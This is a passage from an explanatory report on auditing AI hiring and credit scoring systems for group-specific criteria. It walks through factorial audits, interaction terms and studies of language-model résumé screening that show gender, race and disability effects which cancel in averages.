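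The method might miss a group-specific criterion, such as credit history in the loan example, because its subgroups combine protected traits and the auditor need not see any other attributes. A lender could satisfy the constraint for Black women and every other combination of race and sex while penalizing a short credit history more heavily in one group. To cover that case, the developer would have to include credit history among the attributes that define subgroups.

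### Human judgments with shifting standards

Older screening tools are trained on people's ratings of past applicants, and psychologists have found that people's standards can differ by group in both directions. In two studies by Monica Biernat and Diane Kobrynowicz (1997), participants evaluated simulated job applicants. They set lower standards for minimum competence for women than for men and for Black than for White applicants, but they set higher standards for women and Black applicants when deciding whether an applicant truly had the ability.

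An invented example shows how shifting standards could produce differences that cancel. Suppose a rater considers a man competent after two examples of good work and highly able after five, but considers a woman competent after one and highly able after six. A woman with one example gets a better rating than a man with the same record, and a woman with five gets a worse one. A scoring system trained on these ratings could learn to favor women with few examples and penalize women with many. The two differences would cancel if they were the same size and equal numbers of applicants had one and five examples, but nothing guarantees either condition. Shifting standards can therefore explain why the differences have opposite signs, but not why they would add up to exactly zero.

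People can also change their criteria to suit the applicant they prefer. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) tested this in three experiments. In one, participants considered applicants for police chief who were either streetwise or formally educated. They treated whichever credentials a male applicant had as more important for the job, though they did not credit men and women with different strengths. When the job was professor of women's studies, the preference favored women. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

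This behavior results in different criteria for each group, but within a single job it favors the same gender whatever the applicants' credentials, so the average effect for police chiefs would not be zero. The effects could cancel in an average across jobs with opposite gender stereotypes.

Both pairs of researchers studied people, so their results make it plausible that scoring systems inherit such standards but do not demonstrate it. At least one language model is stricter with women on some criteria and more lenient on others. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) analyzed a model's scores for freelancers and found that the model held women to a stricter standard on how well their industry experience matched the project. The model also penalized women more for pricing their work too low and less for pricing it too high. These differences were smaller than the effects of the professional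 characteristics themselves, and the scores alone cannot show whether the model learned them from human judgments.

### Later training of language models

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, then train it further to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. The models slightly favored women and non-White candidates in an audit of teaching applications by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, published as *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025). The researchers suggest that efforts to correct bias during this later training led to the preference, but say the actual cause is unclear.

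Even if the hypothesis is right, a change in the average does not show that the weights became equal. Suppose a model initially scores applicants by the loan rule, but with c at −30, so the average group effect is −10. Later training that adds 10 points to every score in group B would produce the original loan rule and bring the average effect to zero. An audit that measured only the averages before and after training would record a complete correction, even though d would still be 2.

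Wang and colleagues tested the effect of later training by comparing ten matched pairs of models, with one version in each pair from before the training and one from after. Later training increased women's advantage from 0.03 to 0.13 log odds, Black candidates' advantage from 0.02 to 0.10, and the penalty for disabled candidates from 0.03 to 0.09. This supports the idea that later training shifts average group effects, though in these models it moved them further from zero.

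Much of the growth in women's advantage came from the models becoming more responsive in general. They barely reacted to qualifications before later training, and afterward they gave every qualification roughly three to five times as much weight. Relative to the weight on education, women's advantage was worth about 1.2 years of schooling before and 1.3 after. The advantage still became much larger in actual selections because the models' choices depended less on chance.

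The differences in criteria also grew with later training. The extra weight on women's skills rose from 0.03 to 0.11 per standard deviation, but the relative difference changed little. The models weighed women's skills about 1.9 times as heavily as men's before later training and 1.7 times as heavily after. Some résumés had no work experience and therefore didn't show the candidate's general skills, which were described under each job. Before later training, the models penalized this gap about equally for men and women. Afterward, the penalty was 0.07 larger for women, so their advantage was 0.15 among candidates with experience but 0.08 among those without. Among candidates without experience, later training also added penalties of 0.05 for Black candidates and 0.07 for disabled candidates.

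Other comparisons of models before and after later training have found less uniform results. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models on choices between pairs of applicants in 76 occupations. After later training, the models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten. In one model family with public intermediate versions, the age bias arose when developers trained the model on example answers, the stage that also most improved its selection of applicants by qualifications. These are average effects, so they do not show whether the models came to judge older and younger applicants by different criteria.

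*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) examined expertise scores for prompts that named a demographic group and an occupation. Later training generally raised the scores but left the order of the groups largely unchanged. This weakens any general assumption that later training removes differences between groups, though it does not contradict the shifts that Wang and colleagues measured, because the task was not hiring.

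## Testing each criterion with invented applicants

To estimate an interaction term, an auditor needs applicants from both groups at every level of a qualification. Real applicant pools rarely provide them, because applicants with one qualification tend to have others, and qualifications often differ between groups. Researchers can invent applicants instead. In their 2004 experiment on human employers, Bertrand and Mullainathan varied both the names and the quality of the résumés. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), better résumés in that experiment helped White-named candidates substantially but brought Black-named candidates no comparable gain.

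An experiment on employers can vary only a few attributes, because people have to read every application and each new attribute at least doubles the number of possible applicants. A language model can score hundreds of thousands of applications cheaply, so an auditor can test every combination of attributes in what is called a full factorial audit. Morgane Hoffmann and four colleagues at Malt, a European freelance marketplace, describe one in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. They found that a freelancer's name had almost no average effect but changed how much several qualifications counted.

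### Inventing the applicants

The auditor first chooses the attributes and a few values for each. Hoffmann and colleagues invented applicants who were full-stack developers (they program both the visible and the hidden parts of a website) and took realistic values from the platform's data.

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| First name | European man, European woman, Arabic man |
| Experience | 1, 5 or 9 years |
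| Skills | exact match, close substitute, distant substitute |
| Daily rate | €300, €350, €400, €450 or €500 |
| Reputation on the platform | no projects; one project or five, each with or without a badge |
| Education | bachelor's or master's degree |
| Past employer | large or small |
| Past industry | banking and insurance, or e-commerce |
| Preferred hours | full-time or part-time |
| Preferred location | on-site or remote |

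About 90% of the platform's full-stack developers in France have men's first names. The researchers left out Arabic women's names because those names are extremely rare in this part of the market.

The auditor then generates a profile for every combination of attribute levels. The number of profiles is the product of the number of levels in each attribute, so it grows quickly. Hoffmann and colleagues report 10,800 profiles, but the levels they list multiply to 21,600, which suggests that one of the two-level attributes did not vary independently.

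When the invented profiles include every combination of attributes, the attributes are uncorrelated, so the women's profiles have the same share of beginners, low rates and distant skills as the men's. Among real applicants, a lower average score for women might reflect shorter careers, but here the two groups' careers are identical.

The researchers also invented 16 project briefs, the descriptions clients post to find a freelancer. The briefs varied the recruiter's gender, the client's size, the working hours and the location, with two options for each. All 16 offered €400 a day for six months and asked for five years of experience and the same programming skills.

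### Scoring every combination

Matching 10,800 profiles with 16 briefs gives 172,800 pairs. Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model that Malt was already using, score each pair three times. The instructions were in French and contained nothing about fairness. The model had to estimate the probability that the client would hire the freelancer and justify its answer in at most two sentences. The scale ran from 0 to 10, so one point represents 10 percentage points. The scores ranged from 3 to 9, with a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3.

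With the temperature set to zero, only 2.48% of pairs received different scores across the three runs, and those scores never differed by more than one point. The researchers averaged the three scores, but repeating the runs added little information.

### Estimating the average weights

The next step is to regress the score on all the attributes, without interaction terms. The coefficients measure departures from a reference profile, here a European man with a master's degree, a strong reputation and a full match to the brief. If the set of combinations is complete and balanced, each coefficient is the difference between two average scores. For example, the coefficient for a female name is the average score of all women's profiles minus that of all European men's profiles.

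| Departure from the reference profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the client asked for | −2.25 |
| No projects on the platform | −1.2 |
| Distant skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the client requires presence | −0.5 |
| Close substitute skills | −0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree | −0.06 |
| Past work in another industry | −0.05 |
| Female name | +0.002, not significant |
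| Arabic name | +0.001, not significant |

The model also took off 0.3 to 0.6 points when the daily rate was above or below the client's €400. In one justification it treated a low rate as a possible sign of limited experience.

On average, a female name changed the estimated hiring probability by 0.02 percentage points and an Arabic name by 0.01. A paired audit of the same profiles would have produced the same averages, and the system would have passed.

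The regression accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, and a random forest, a method that can also capture interactions, accounts for 93%. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the model scores freelancers roughly as a weighted sum of their attributes. But a good fit is weak evidence about whether the weights differ by group. The largest difference they report for Arabic names, 0.071 points for inexperienced freelancers, accounts for at most about 0.03% of the variation in scores, so it would hardly affect the fit even if it were real.

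### Adding the interaction terms

To find out whether the weights differ, the auditor adds a product of group and attribute for every attribute:

score = a + c·G + (b₁·x₁ + b₂·x₂ + …) + (d₁·G·x₁ + d₂·G·x₂ + …)

This is the equation from the loan example with more attributes, and G is now 1 for freelancers with an Arabic name. Fitting a separate regression to each group and subtracting the coefficients gives the same numbers, but the combined equation makes it easier to test whether a difference is statistically significant.

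Arabic-named men who matched the brief perfectly scored 0.026 points lower than European men with the same profile. Inexperience lowered the Arabic-named men's scores by about 2.18 points, compared with 2.25 for European men, a difference of 0.071 points. Having no projects on the platform lowered the Arabic-named men's scores by 0.068 points more than it lowered European men's.

These estimates produce an average near zero when each is weighted by the share of pairs it applies to. The shares below assume that every level is equally common.

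| Estimate for Arabic-named men | Points | Share of pairs | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference at the reference profile | −0.026 | all | −0.026 |
| Too little experience | +0.071 | 1/3 | +0.024 |
| Distant skills | +0.019 | 1/3 | +0.006 |
| Prefers remote work, client requires presence | +0.029 | 1/4 | +0.007 |
| Rate €100 below the client's | +0.033 | 1/5 | +0.007 |
| Five projects but no badge | −0.039 | 1/5 | −0.008 |
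| No projects | −0.068 | 1/5 | −0.014 |
| Total | | | −0.004 |

The positive contributions sum to +0.044 and the negative ones to −0.048, for a total of −0.004. This is close to the reported average of +0.001, and smaller interactions missing from the table could explain the difference. The contributions in this real scoring system largely cancel, though on a very small scale.

The zero average effect depends on the makeup of the invented pool, in which only a fifth of freelancers have no projects. Under the same estimates, Arabic-named men would have an average disadvantage of 0.05 points if nobody had any projects, and an average advantage of 0.02 points if everyone had the strongest reputation.

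Women's scores show a similar mixture. The model was stricter with women on industry experience and low rates, but more lenient on high rates, inexperience and having only a bachelor's degree. At the reference profile, women and European men scored almost the same. Hoffmann and colleagues mostly report the direction of the differences for women, not their size, but they do report that women with a bachelor's degree received an extra 0.014 points, which offsets about a quarter of the average penalty of 0.06 for that degree.

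### Percentages and points

Most of the percentages in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* are shares of a penalty, not of the score. The greater leniency toward inexperienced Arabic-named men appears as 3.16%, which is 0.071 divided by a penalty of 2.25. The extra penalty for having no projects appears as 5.73%, which is 0.068 divided by a penalty of about 1.19. The −0.31% difference at the reference profile is instead a share of that profile's whole score, about 8.4.

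A percentage can therefore look large because the penalty is small. The highest percentage for Arabic-named men is 12.51%, for having five projects but no badge, yet it amounts to only 0.039 points. The 3.16% for inexperience amounts to almost twice as many points. The percentage measures how unequally the model applied a criterion, but how much that inequality could change a freelancer's score depends on the difference in points.

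All of these differences are small in points. The largest, 0.071, is about a twentieth of the scores' standard deviation, or 0.7 percentage points of estimated hiring probability. An average this small can still include larger changes for a few people. If the model moved its scores only in whole points, a difference of 0.071 would mean that it shifted about 7 in 100 inexperienced profiles by a full point and left the rest unchanged.

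Hoffmann and colleagues describe the criteria as "fundamentally different" for different groups, which overstates these results. Experience carried by far the most weight for every group, and Arabic-named men lost about 97% as much for lacking it as European men did.

They also conclude that weak signals, such as a low reputation or a partial skill match, hurt minority candidates more. This is true of reputation for Arabic-named men, but the model penalized them less than European men for inexperience, distant skills, an unsuitable work arrangement and a low rate. The women's results are also mixed. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the weights differed slightly between groups, in both directions.

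### What the Malt audit can establish

The researchers ran the same analysis with education in place of ethnicity. Freelancers with a bachelor's degree started about 0.10 points lower than those with a master's degree. They lost 0.066 points less for inexperience and 0.043 less for preferring remote work when the client required on-site work, but about 0.015 more for a skill mismatch. These differences are about as large as those for Arabic names.

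A difference in weights can thus arise between two ordinary job criteria, possibly because a serious weakness leaves less room for a second one to lower the score. This could explain some of the leniency toward freelancers with a bachelor's degree, who start lower. It does not explain the result well for Arabic-named men, who start only 0.026 points lower but gain 0.071 when they are inexperienced.

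The model in this audit scored every combination and nearly always repeated its answer, so the differences are close to exact for these profiles and briefs. They may not hold for other names, briefs or wordings. The audit used only three categories of name and did not measure how much the weights change between two names that signal the same group, so some of the differences may come from particular names rather than from ethnicity or gender.

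Hoffmann and colleagues clustered their standard errors by brief to allow for similarities among scores for the same brief. That leaves only 16 clusters, and with so few, the method tends to understate uncertainty. Wang and colleagues did not cluster by model because they considered 20 models too few for reliable results. The Malt briefs are also very alike, since they describe the same job at the same pay. With so many interaction terms, some will also look significant by chance.

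The choice of reference profile affects what the estimates mean. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), an experiment on attitudes to AI hiring, explains that interactions between randomized attributes are causal effects but depend on the reference levels. For example, the extra penalty for Arabic-named men without projects is 0.068 relative to freelancers with a strong reputation, but 0.029 relative to freelancers with five projects and no badge. The difference of −0.026 at the reference profile describes even fewer people, because only about one profile in several thousand matches that profile on everything except the name.

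The results also come from a single, old model. Later audits have tested successors such as Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, but the Malt data do not show whether newer models have the same weights.

### Ranking freelancers and hiring copywriters

Employers often compare applicants instead of scoring them one at a time, so Hoffmann and colleagues ran a second version in which the model ranked three randomly chosen profiles for the same brief. Skills became by far the most important criterion, while experience and reputation lost weight. Female and Arabic names gained weight, as did education and past employers.

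This suggests that a name may matter more when a model has to separate similar candidates, but the evidence is preliminary. The researchers compared the absolute sizes of the weights, which do not show whom the names helped. Random error also makes an absolute weight positive when the true weight is zero, so some of the increase could be noise. The paper gives the same instructions for ranking as for scoring, so it is unclear what the model was asked to do.

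When Vohra and Ravikiran had newer models rank job applicants, the estimated preference for Black names was +0.038 in units of candidate strength, with an interval from −0.156 to +0.202. The interval includes a modest preference in either direction.

A third version of the Malt audit replaced the developers with search-engine copywriters. Most of the platform's freelancers in that occupation are women. The model gave women significantly lower scores on average and gave men with Arabic names slightly higher ones. The zero average effects for developers did not hold for the copywriters, even though the model, the method and most of the attributes were the same.

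### The lowest-rated group without a special criterion

A factorial audit can identify the lowest-rated combination of attributes without finding any group-specific criterion. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested 18 models on applications for credit, a job and a rented home. Five two-level attributes (gender, race, age, citizenship and education) gave 32 profiles per setting. Each model rated each profile ten times on a scale from 0 to 100, producing 17,280 ratings.

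To estimate the effect of a degree, Chupilkin compared 16 pairs of profiles that were identical in the other four attributes and averaged the differences. The ratings favored women, Black applicants and degree holders in all three settings:

| Average effect on the rating, in points | Credit | Hiring | Housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | +0.53 | +0.37 | +0.72 |
| Black instead of White | +0.94 | +1.14 | +1.62 |
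| Degree instead of no degree | +1.54 | +2.13 | +1.22 |

White men without degrees had the lowest average rating in every setting. This could be because the models penalized White men more than other applicants for lacking a degree, or because the separate penalties for being White, being male and lacking a degree added up. If the effects only added up, the average rating of White men without degrees would be the overall average minus half of each effect, or about 75.8 in credit, 92.9 in hiring and 86.7 in housing. The published averages were close to these, at 75.9, 92.7 and 86.6.

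The group's position is therefore almost exactly what separate effects would produce, and there is no sign that lacking a degree counted against White men more. The check is not conclusive, because lacking a degree could count more against men and less against White applicants, and the two differences could cancel out in this group. Chupilkin did not report interactions between education and race or gender, but anyone with the data could estimate them.

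### Candidates who are better by construction

Another way to test criteria is to remove a known qualification from a résumé and check whether a model prefers the original. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 186 job descriptions and generated a résumé for each that met exactly the listed requirements. They then removed one to three required qualifications, or added one to three preferred ones, so that one résumé in each pair was clearly better. They asked nine models to pick the better candidate or decline to choose.

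Names on the résumés signaled race and gender. The researchers counted how often a model failed to pick the stronger candidate, which they call over-assessment of the weaker one:

| Weaker candidate | Stronger candidate not chosen |
|---|---|
| White man | 39% |
| White woman | 42% |
| Black man | 44% |
| Black woman | 46% |

The models applied the strictest standard to White men with weaker qualifications, although Castleman and colleagues describe the rates as similar. Most errors in the study were abstentions rather than choices of the weaker candidate.

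These rates do not show that the models applied different criteria. A small uniform bonus for Black women would have the same effect, because it could make up for one missing qualification in a close comparison. Separating the two explanations would require estimating how much each missing qualification counted against each group, but the rates combine all qualifications.

In the same study, when a man and a woman were equally qualified for a job as a wind turbine technician, GPT-5 chose the man in 17% of pairs, the woman in 17%, and declined to choose in the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined every time. Both models have a gender gap of zero, but GPT-5 chose one of two equal candidates in about a third of the pairs. As with GPT-5.4-mini's changed answers, these choices may have been arbitrary.

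### Names on weakened résumés

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, used a similar method for 14 jobs in India, with four models whose weights are public. For each job they started from a résumé that met the requirements, then removed one, two or three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. They never combined removals with additions, which gave 15 versions per job instead of the 64 in a full factorial design.

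The study found that whether an audit can detect a criterion depends on the form of the answer. After the researchers removed three required qualifications, the model Nemotron-3-Ultra gave a lower average score in all 14 jobs but shortlisted the candidate less often in only 2. MiniMax-M3 lowered its score in 13 jobs and its shortlisting rate in 5. An audit that records only yes or no, like the one by Gao and colleagues, could therefore miss a difference in criteria that appears in scores.

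To test the effect of names, Roy and colleagues put 400 first names on two versions of each résumé, the original and one without three required qualifications. The names signaled five racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Nemotron-3-Ultra produced 29 significant differences between groups, and the other three models produced none. For one orthopedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron gave a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

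These tests compared the groups on the original résumés and, separately, on the weakened ones. If a criterion were group-specific, the gap between groups would differ between the two versions, but Roy and colleagues did not test that difference. A significant gap on one version and a nonsignificant gap on the other would not show that the gaps differ, because they might still be nearly equal.

In a parallel test, the researchers compared surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes with other surnames. They found no significant association with scores, but some individual pairs received very different scores. GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" the same score of 85 for a software job. When two qualifications were missing, it gave Nadar, the surname associated with the protected groups, 55 and Duraisamy 78. Nemotron-3-Ultra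 produced a gap in the other direction for a legal job. Two names had both scored 88, but the one associated with a protected group fell to 78 and the other fell to 55.

Such pairs look like the cancellation that an average test would miss, since the names score equally on a strong résumé and far apart on a weak one, in opposite directions. But the researchers chose them after seeing the results. Each résumé had 80 versions with different names, giving 3,160 possible pairs, some of which would differ widely by chance. The examples are a reason to test the interaction properly.

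### A disability penalty that reverses with skill

The audit by Wang and colleagues provides stronger evidence on interactions, because it covered many models and occupations. It was factorial only in gender, race and disability. The researchers drew qualifications at random, which let them use continuous measures of skill and experience without generating every combination.

On average, disabled candidates' log odds of selection were 0.07 lower, but each standard deviation of general skill raised their log odds by 0.14 more than it did for otherwise similar candidates without a disability. The disadvantage therefore disappears about half a standard deviation above average skill. At one standard deviation below average, a disabled candidate's odds of selection are about 18% lower than those of an otherwise identical candidate without a disability, and at one standard deviation above, they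 are about 7% higher.

A year of work experience added 0.51 to the log odds of a White man without a disability. Disability reduced the value of that year by 0.008, or less than 2%, while being a woman increased it by 0.021, or about 4%. These relative differences are as small as most of those in the Malt audit. By contrast, disability increased the weight on general skill by more than two-thirds, from 0.19 for a White man without a disability.

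## When the direction of bias depends on the job or the employer

The Malt audit found differences among applicants for the same job. A scoring system can also favor one group in some jobs and another group in others. In the formula for the conditional group effect, c + d·x, x then describes the job instead of the applicant, for example the share of women among its current workers. If the system favors men where that share is low and women where it is high, the effects can average to zero across jobs.

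An auditor can detect this kind of cancellation by running an ordinary average test separately for each job, but that test would miss effects that cancel out among applicants for the same job. Offsetting effects across jobs do not help the individual applicant, since a woman who wants to be a roofer gains nothing if the same system favors women for nursing.

### Six models and 98 occupations

*Automating inequality?*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on November 16, 2026, tested language models both as writers and as screeners of résumés. According to Antipov (2026), in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*, the six models were Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 3, GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek 3.2. The models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 US occupations, 60 per model for each occupation. The researchers assigned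 each applicant's gender at random and kept the rest of the request the same. They then had language models score the applicants and suggest salaries.

| Occupations | Women's average score compared with men's |
|---|---|
| Women are at most 10% of workers | about 2.7% lower |
| Women are more than 80% of workers | higher by about the same amount |
| All 98 occupations | almost equal |

SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) includes a comment by Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School. He says the models mirror the labor market, because they penalize women where women are a minority and men where men are a minority.

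Such a pattern should produce a near-zero average in a balanced sample of occupations. Suppose the gap rises in a straight line from −2.7% where women hold 5% of jobs to +2.7% where they hold 90%. The line crosses zero at 47.5%, so the average gap is zero if women's average share across the sampled occupations is also 47.5%. The scores would still penalize women at an employer that hires only for male-dominated trades, and men at one that hires only for female-dominated care work.

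Carrasco Farré suggests that the reversal explains why earlier studies of gender bias in language models contradicted one another. The audit of teaching applications by Gaebler and colleagues is consistent with this, since it found a preference for women and most US schoolteachers are women. But Wang and colleagues found an average advantage for women across 177 occupations, so the mix of occupations can't be the whole explanation.

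Bias may also depend on whether a model compares candidates or rates them one at a time. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes an experiment where models chose between a man's résumé and a woman's, and picked the woman's more often across a range of professions. When the models rated résumés one at a time, the ratings for men and women were closer to equal. Wang and colleagues also used choices between pairs, and the Malt rankings likewise suggested that names may matter more when a model compares candidates.

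### From a small score gap to a different pass rate

The researchers also simulated a first screening. In occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of jobs, women's pass rate was 4.8 percentage points lower than men's. A small difference in scores can have this effect when many applicants are close to the cutoff. If scores follow a bell curve and about half of applicants pass, a gap of 0.12 standard deviations between men's and women's average scores is enough.

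An auditor who tests these occupations separately might still find no violation of the four-fifths rule. If 50% of men passed, 45.2% of women would, and the impact ratio would be 0.90. With a gap of 4.8 points, the ratio falls below the rule's 0.8 threshold only when fewer than 24% of men pass. Separate tests therefore show the direction of the gap, but the auditor still needs a significance test or a stricter threshold to flag it.

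Carrasco Farré considers the differences small but argues that they still matter because an automated system can repeat them across thousands or even millions of applications.

### The résumé's wording and the stated gender

A gap in scores between these men and women could come from the résumés, since the models wrote men's and women's résumés differently. They more often described women as friendly, helpful and willing to take on extra duties. The researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, then trained a classifier on the remaining text. It correctly guessed whether a résumé was for a man or a woman 81% of the time.

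The researchers also changed the stated gender on the same résumé to separate the two possible causes. Antipov reports that this alone could change the score, and that the wording had an effect too. Changing the stated gender is a paired audit, so it measures a group effect. The wording effect is different because an employer's system could penalize language typical of women's résumés without any information about gender, so removing names would not prevent it.

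When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested salaries that were on average 1.6% lower for women than for comparable men, or about $79 less on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large pay gaps, the difference reached about $186. A test of average differences would detect this bias in pay but miss the bias in screening scores.

### Instructions to be neutral or to favor women

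Many companies rely on written instructions to prevent bias, according to Carrasco Farré. In this experiment, asking the models to be neutral changed almost nothing. SMC España reports that asking them to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20%, an overcorrection that occurred regardless of occupation.

An instruction to favor women is a poor remedy for a bias that changes direction. It raises women's scores in both nursing and construction, although women are at a disadvantage in only one of them. The increase is also more than seven times the size of the original gap. In the equation, the instruction adds a large amount to c, although the bias it is meant to correct is in d.

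More detailed information about education and experience made the résumés less stereotyped. It did not remove the bias in how the models evaluated them.

### Differences between models and gender signals

Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that the pattern varied by model and by how gender was signaled. When the researchers used men's and women's names instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still suggested lower salaries for women in occupations with large pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite. An average across models can therefore hide differences between them, just as an average across occupations hides differences between occupations. Employers normally use one model, so they need the results for that model.

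The researchers registered the experiment in advance in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), which specified 45,000 résumés and a condition in which the model is not told the applicant's gender. The main outcomes it lists are gender differences in the résumés and in screening rates. It does not mention a reversal between male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. An earlier summary of the project by Elass and three colleagues reported simply that the models discriminated against women. The later result could differ because the models or the occupations changed.

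All the experiments were in English and referred to the US labor market. No employer acted on the scores, so the 4.8 points come from a simulation and don't measure lost interviews.

### A callback rate of exactly 50%

In *Automating inequality?*, the average across occupations happened to be close to zero. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, deliberately set the average to zero and measured the differences that remained. They used 332,044 English-language job ads active on an Indian government job portal between 2020 and 2022. For each ad, they asked a model which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", to interview. They also varied the order of the titles to check that the order did not drive the results.

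They tested six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading models of 2026. The female callback rate is the share of choices that went to Ms. X:

female callback rate = choices of Ms. X ÷ (choices of Ms. X + choices of Mr. X)

It ranged from 1.4% for Ministral to 87.3% for Gemma. Llama-3.1 was the most balanced, at 41.0%, and declined to choose in 6% of cases. A test of the average group effect would have detected the bias in Ministral and Gemma.

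Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi then removed the average bias. Each model assigns a probability to answering "Ms.", and normally recommends the woman if that probability exceeds a threshold. The researchers moved each model's threshold until it recommended women for exactly half of the ads. A developer might make this kind of adjustment to pass a test of average bias.

They measured the remaining differences with the dissimilarity index, which compares how two groups are spread across occupations:

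index = ½ × sum over occupations of |share of women's callbacks in the occupation − share of men's callbacks in the occupation|

The segregation index is 0% when women's and men's callbacks have the same distribution across occupations, and 100% when no occupation has callbacks for both. After the adjustment, it ranged from 21% for Granite and Qwen to 38% for Gemma.

An invented example shows how large a difference this is. Suppose there are 100 construction ads and 100 personal care ads, and a model makes these choices:

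| | Construction | Personal care | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the woman | 31 | 69 | 100 |
| Chooses the man | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The overall female callback rate is 50%. Construction accounts for 31% of women's callbacks and 69% of men's, and these shares are reversed for personal care, so the index is ½ × (38 + 38) = 38%. An index of 21% corresponds to choosing the woman for about 40 of the construction ads and 60 of the personal care ads. Since the two candidates differ only in their title, the gap between the jobs comes from how the model responds to gender in each one.

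Equal callback rates did not guarantee equal pay either. Most models tended to recommend women for jobs with lower advertised wages. The gap ranged from about 9% for Llama-3.1 (9 log points) to 57% for Ministral (84 log points). The older Llama-3 instead recommended women for jobs that paid about 16% more. Only 36% of the ads listed a salary range, so these figures may not represent the rest.

### Differences between ads

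The wording of the ad also affected Llama-3.1's choices. It was more likely to recommend women when an ad mentioned writing, recruitment or career counseling, and less likely when the ad mentioned coding, hardware or finance. Among computing skills, typing and basic word processing favored women, while advanced coding favored men. Flexible jobs favored women, and jobs with night shifts or frequent travel favored men. The individual words in an ad explained nearly half of the variation in how likely the model was to choose the woman, when tested on ads not used to fit the relationship.

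Even an average for a single occupation can hide opposite effects. If a company posts one programming job with flexible hours and another with frequent travel, the model might favor a woman for the first and a man for the second. An audit would have to use the text of the actual ads to find this.

Some ads explicitly stated a preference for men or women, and the models largely followed it. But only about 2% of ads stated one, too few to explain an index of 21% or more.

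Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also prompted Llama-3.1 to adopt different personalities. Its female callback rate fell to 11% with a disagreeable personality and rose above 95% with one very open to new experience. The open version had more occupational segregation than the original. The disagreeable version had less, particularly after the researchers equalized the callback rates, even though its female callback rate was much further from 50% than the original's. A prompt that moves the average toward parity can therefore leave the differences between jobs unchanged or make them larger. The disagreeable version also refused to choose much more often, so its results come from a more selective set of answers.

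### Large employers with opposite preferences

Human employers showed a similar pattern before language models screened résumés. Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest US companies and recorded which applications led to a callback. The companies together employ 15 million people. The experiment ran from October 2019 to April 2021, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyzed the data.

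Averaged across companies, the difference in callback rates between men and women was not statistically significant. But the gap varied from company to company, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, because some favored men and others favored women. The overall callback rate was about 24%, so a company one standard deviation from the average would call back one group roughly a tenth more often than the other.

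Each company received about 770 applications. If half came from men and half from women, chance alone would make the observed gaps differ by about 3 points from company to company. The standard deviation of 2.7 points estimates the variation that remains after subtracting this noise. It is good evidence that companies differ, but the observed gap at any one company is a poor guide to that company's behavior.

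The experiment is a closer precedent for opposite biases canceling out across employers than across occupations. But companies also advertise different kinds of entry-level jobs, so part of the difference between, for example, a retailer and a trucking company could come from the jobs rather than the company's culture or procedures. This distinction matters less to an applicant, because in either case a national average near zero does not describe how a particular company treats men or women.

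### Pooled selection rates at pymetrics

Bommasani and colleagues also studied a commercial system that scores real applicants. The vendor, pymetrics, asks applicants to play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and planning ability. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1, and the researchers count a score above 0.5 as a recommendation.

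The data cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Employers are unlikely to consider applicants the model does not recommend. The researchers compared selection rates pooled across all positions with the results for each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

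| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with adverse impact | After correction for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 17.6% | 10.6% |

Every group passed the four-fifths rule in the pooled data, as the vendor's researchers had found earlier. Yet 136 of the 772 positions with enough data (17.6%) showed adverse impact on Black applicants. The share falls to 10.6% after correcting for false positives from running many tests. The positions still flagged received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, they would have recommended 11,513 more of the 39,986 applications that Black applicants sent to these positions.

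### Why the pymetrics case is different

The selection rate for Black applicants is 5.8 points below the rate for White applicants, so the pooled gap is not zero. Race is also not an input to the models, so two applicants with the same game results get the same score for the same position, whatever their race. The finding is therefore not a case of group-specific criteria that cancel. It concerns raw differences in selection rates, which in US law would be a question of disparate impact.

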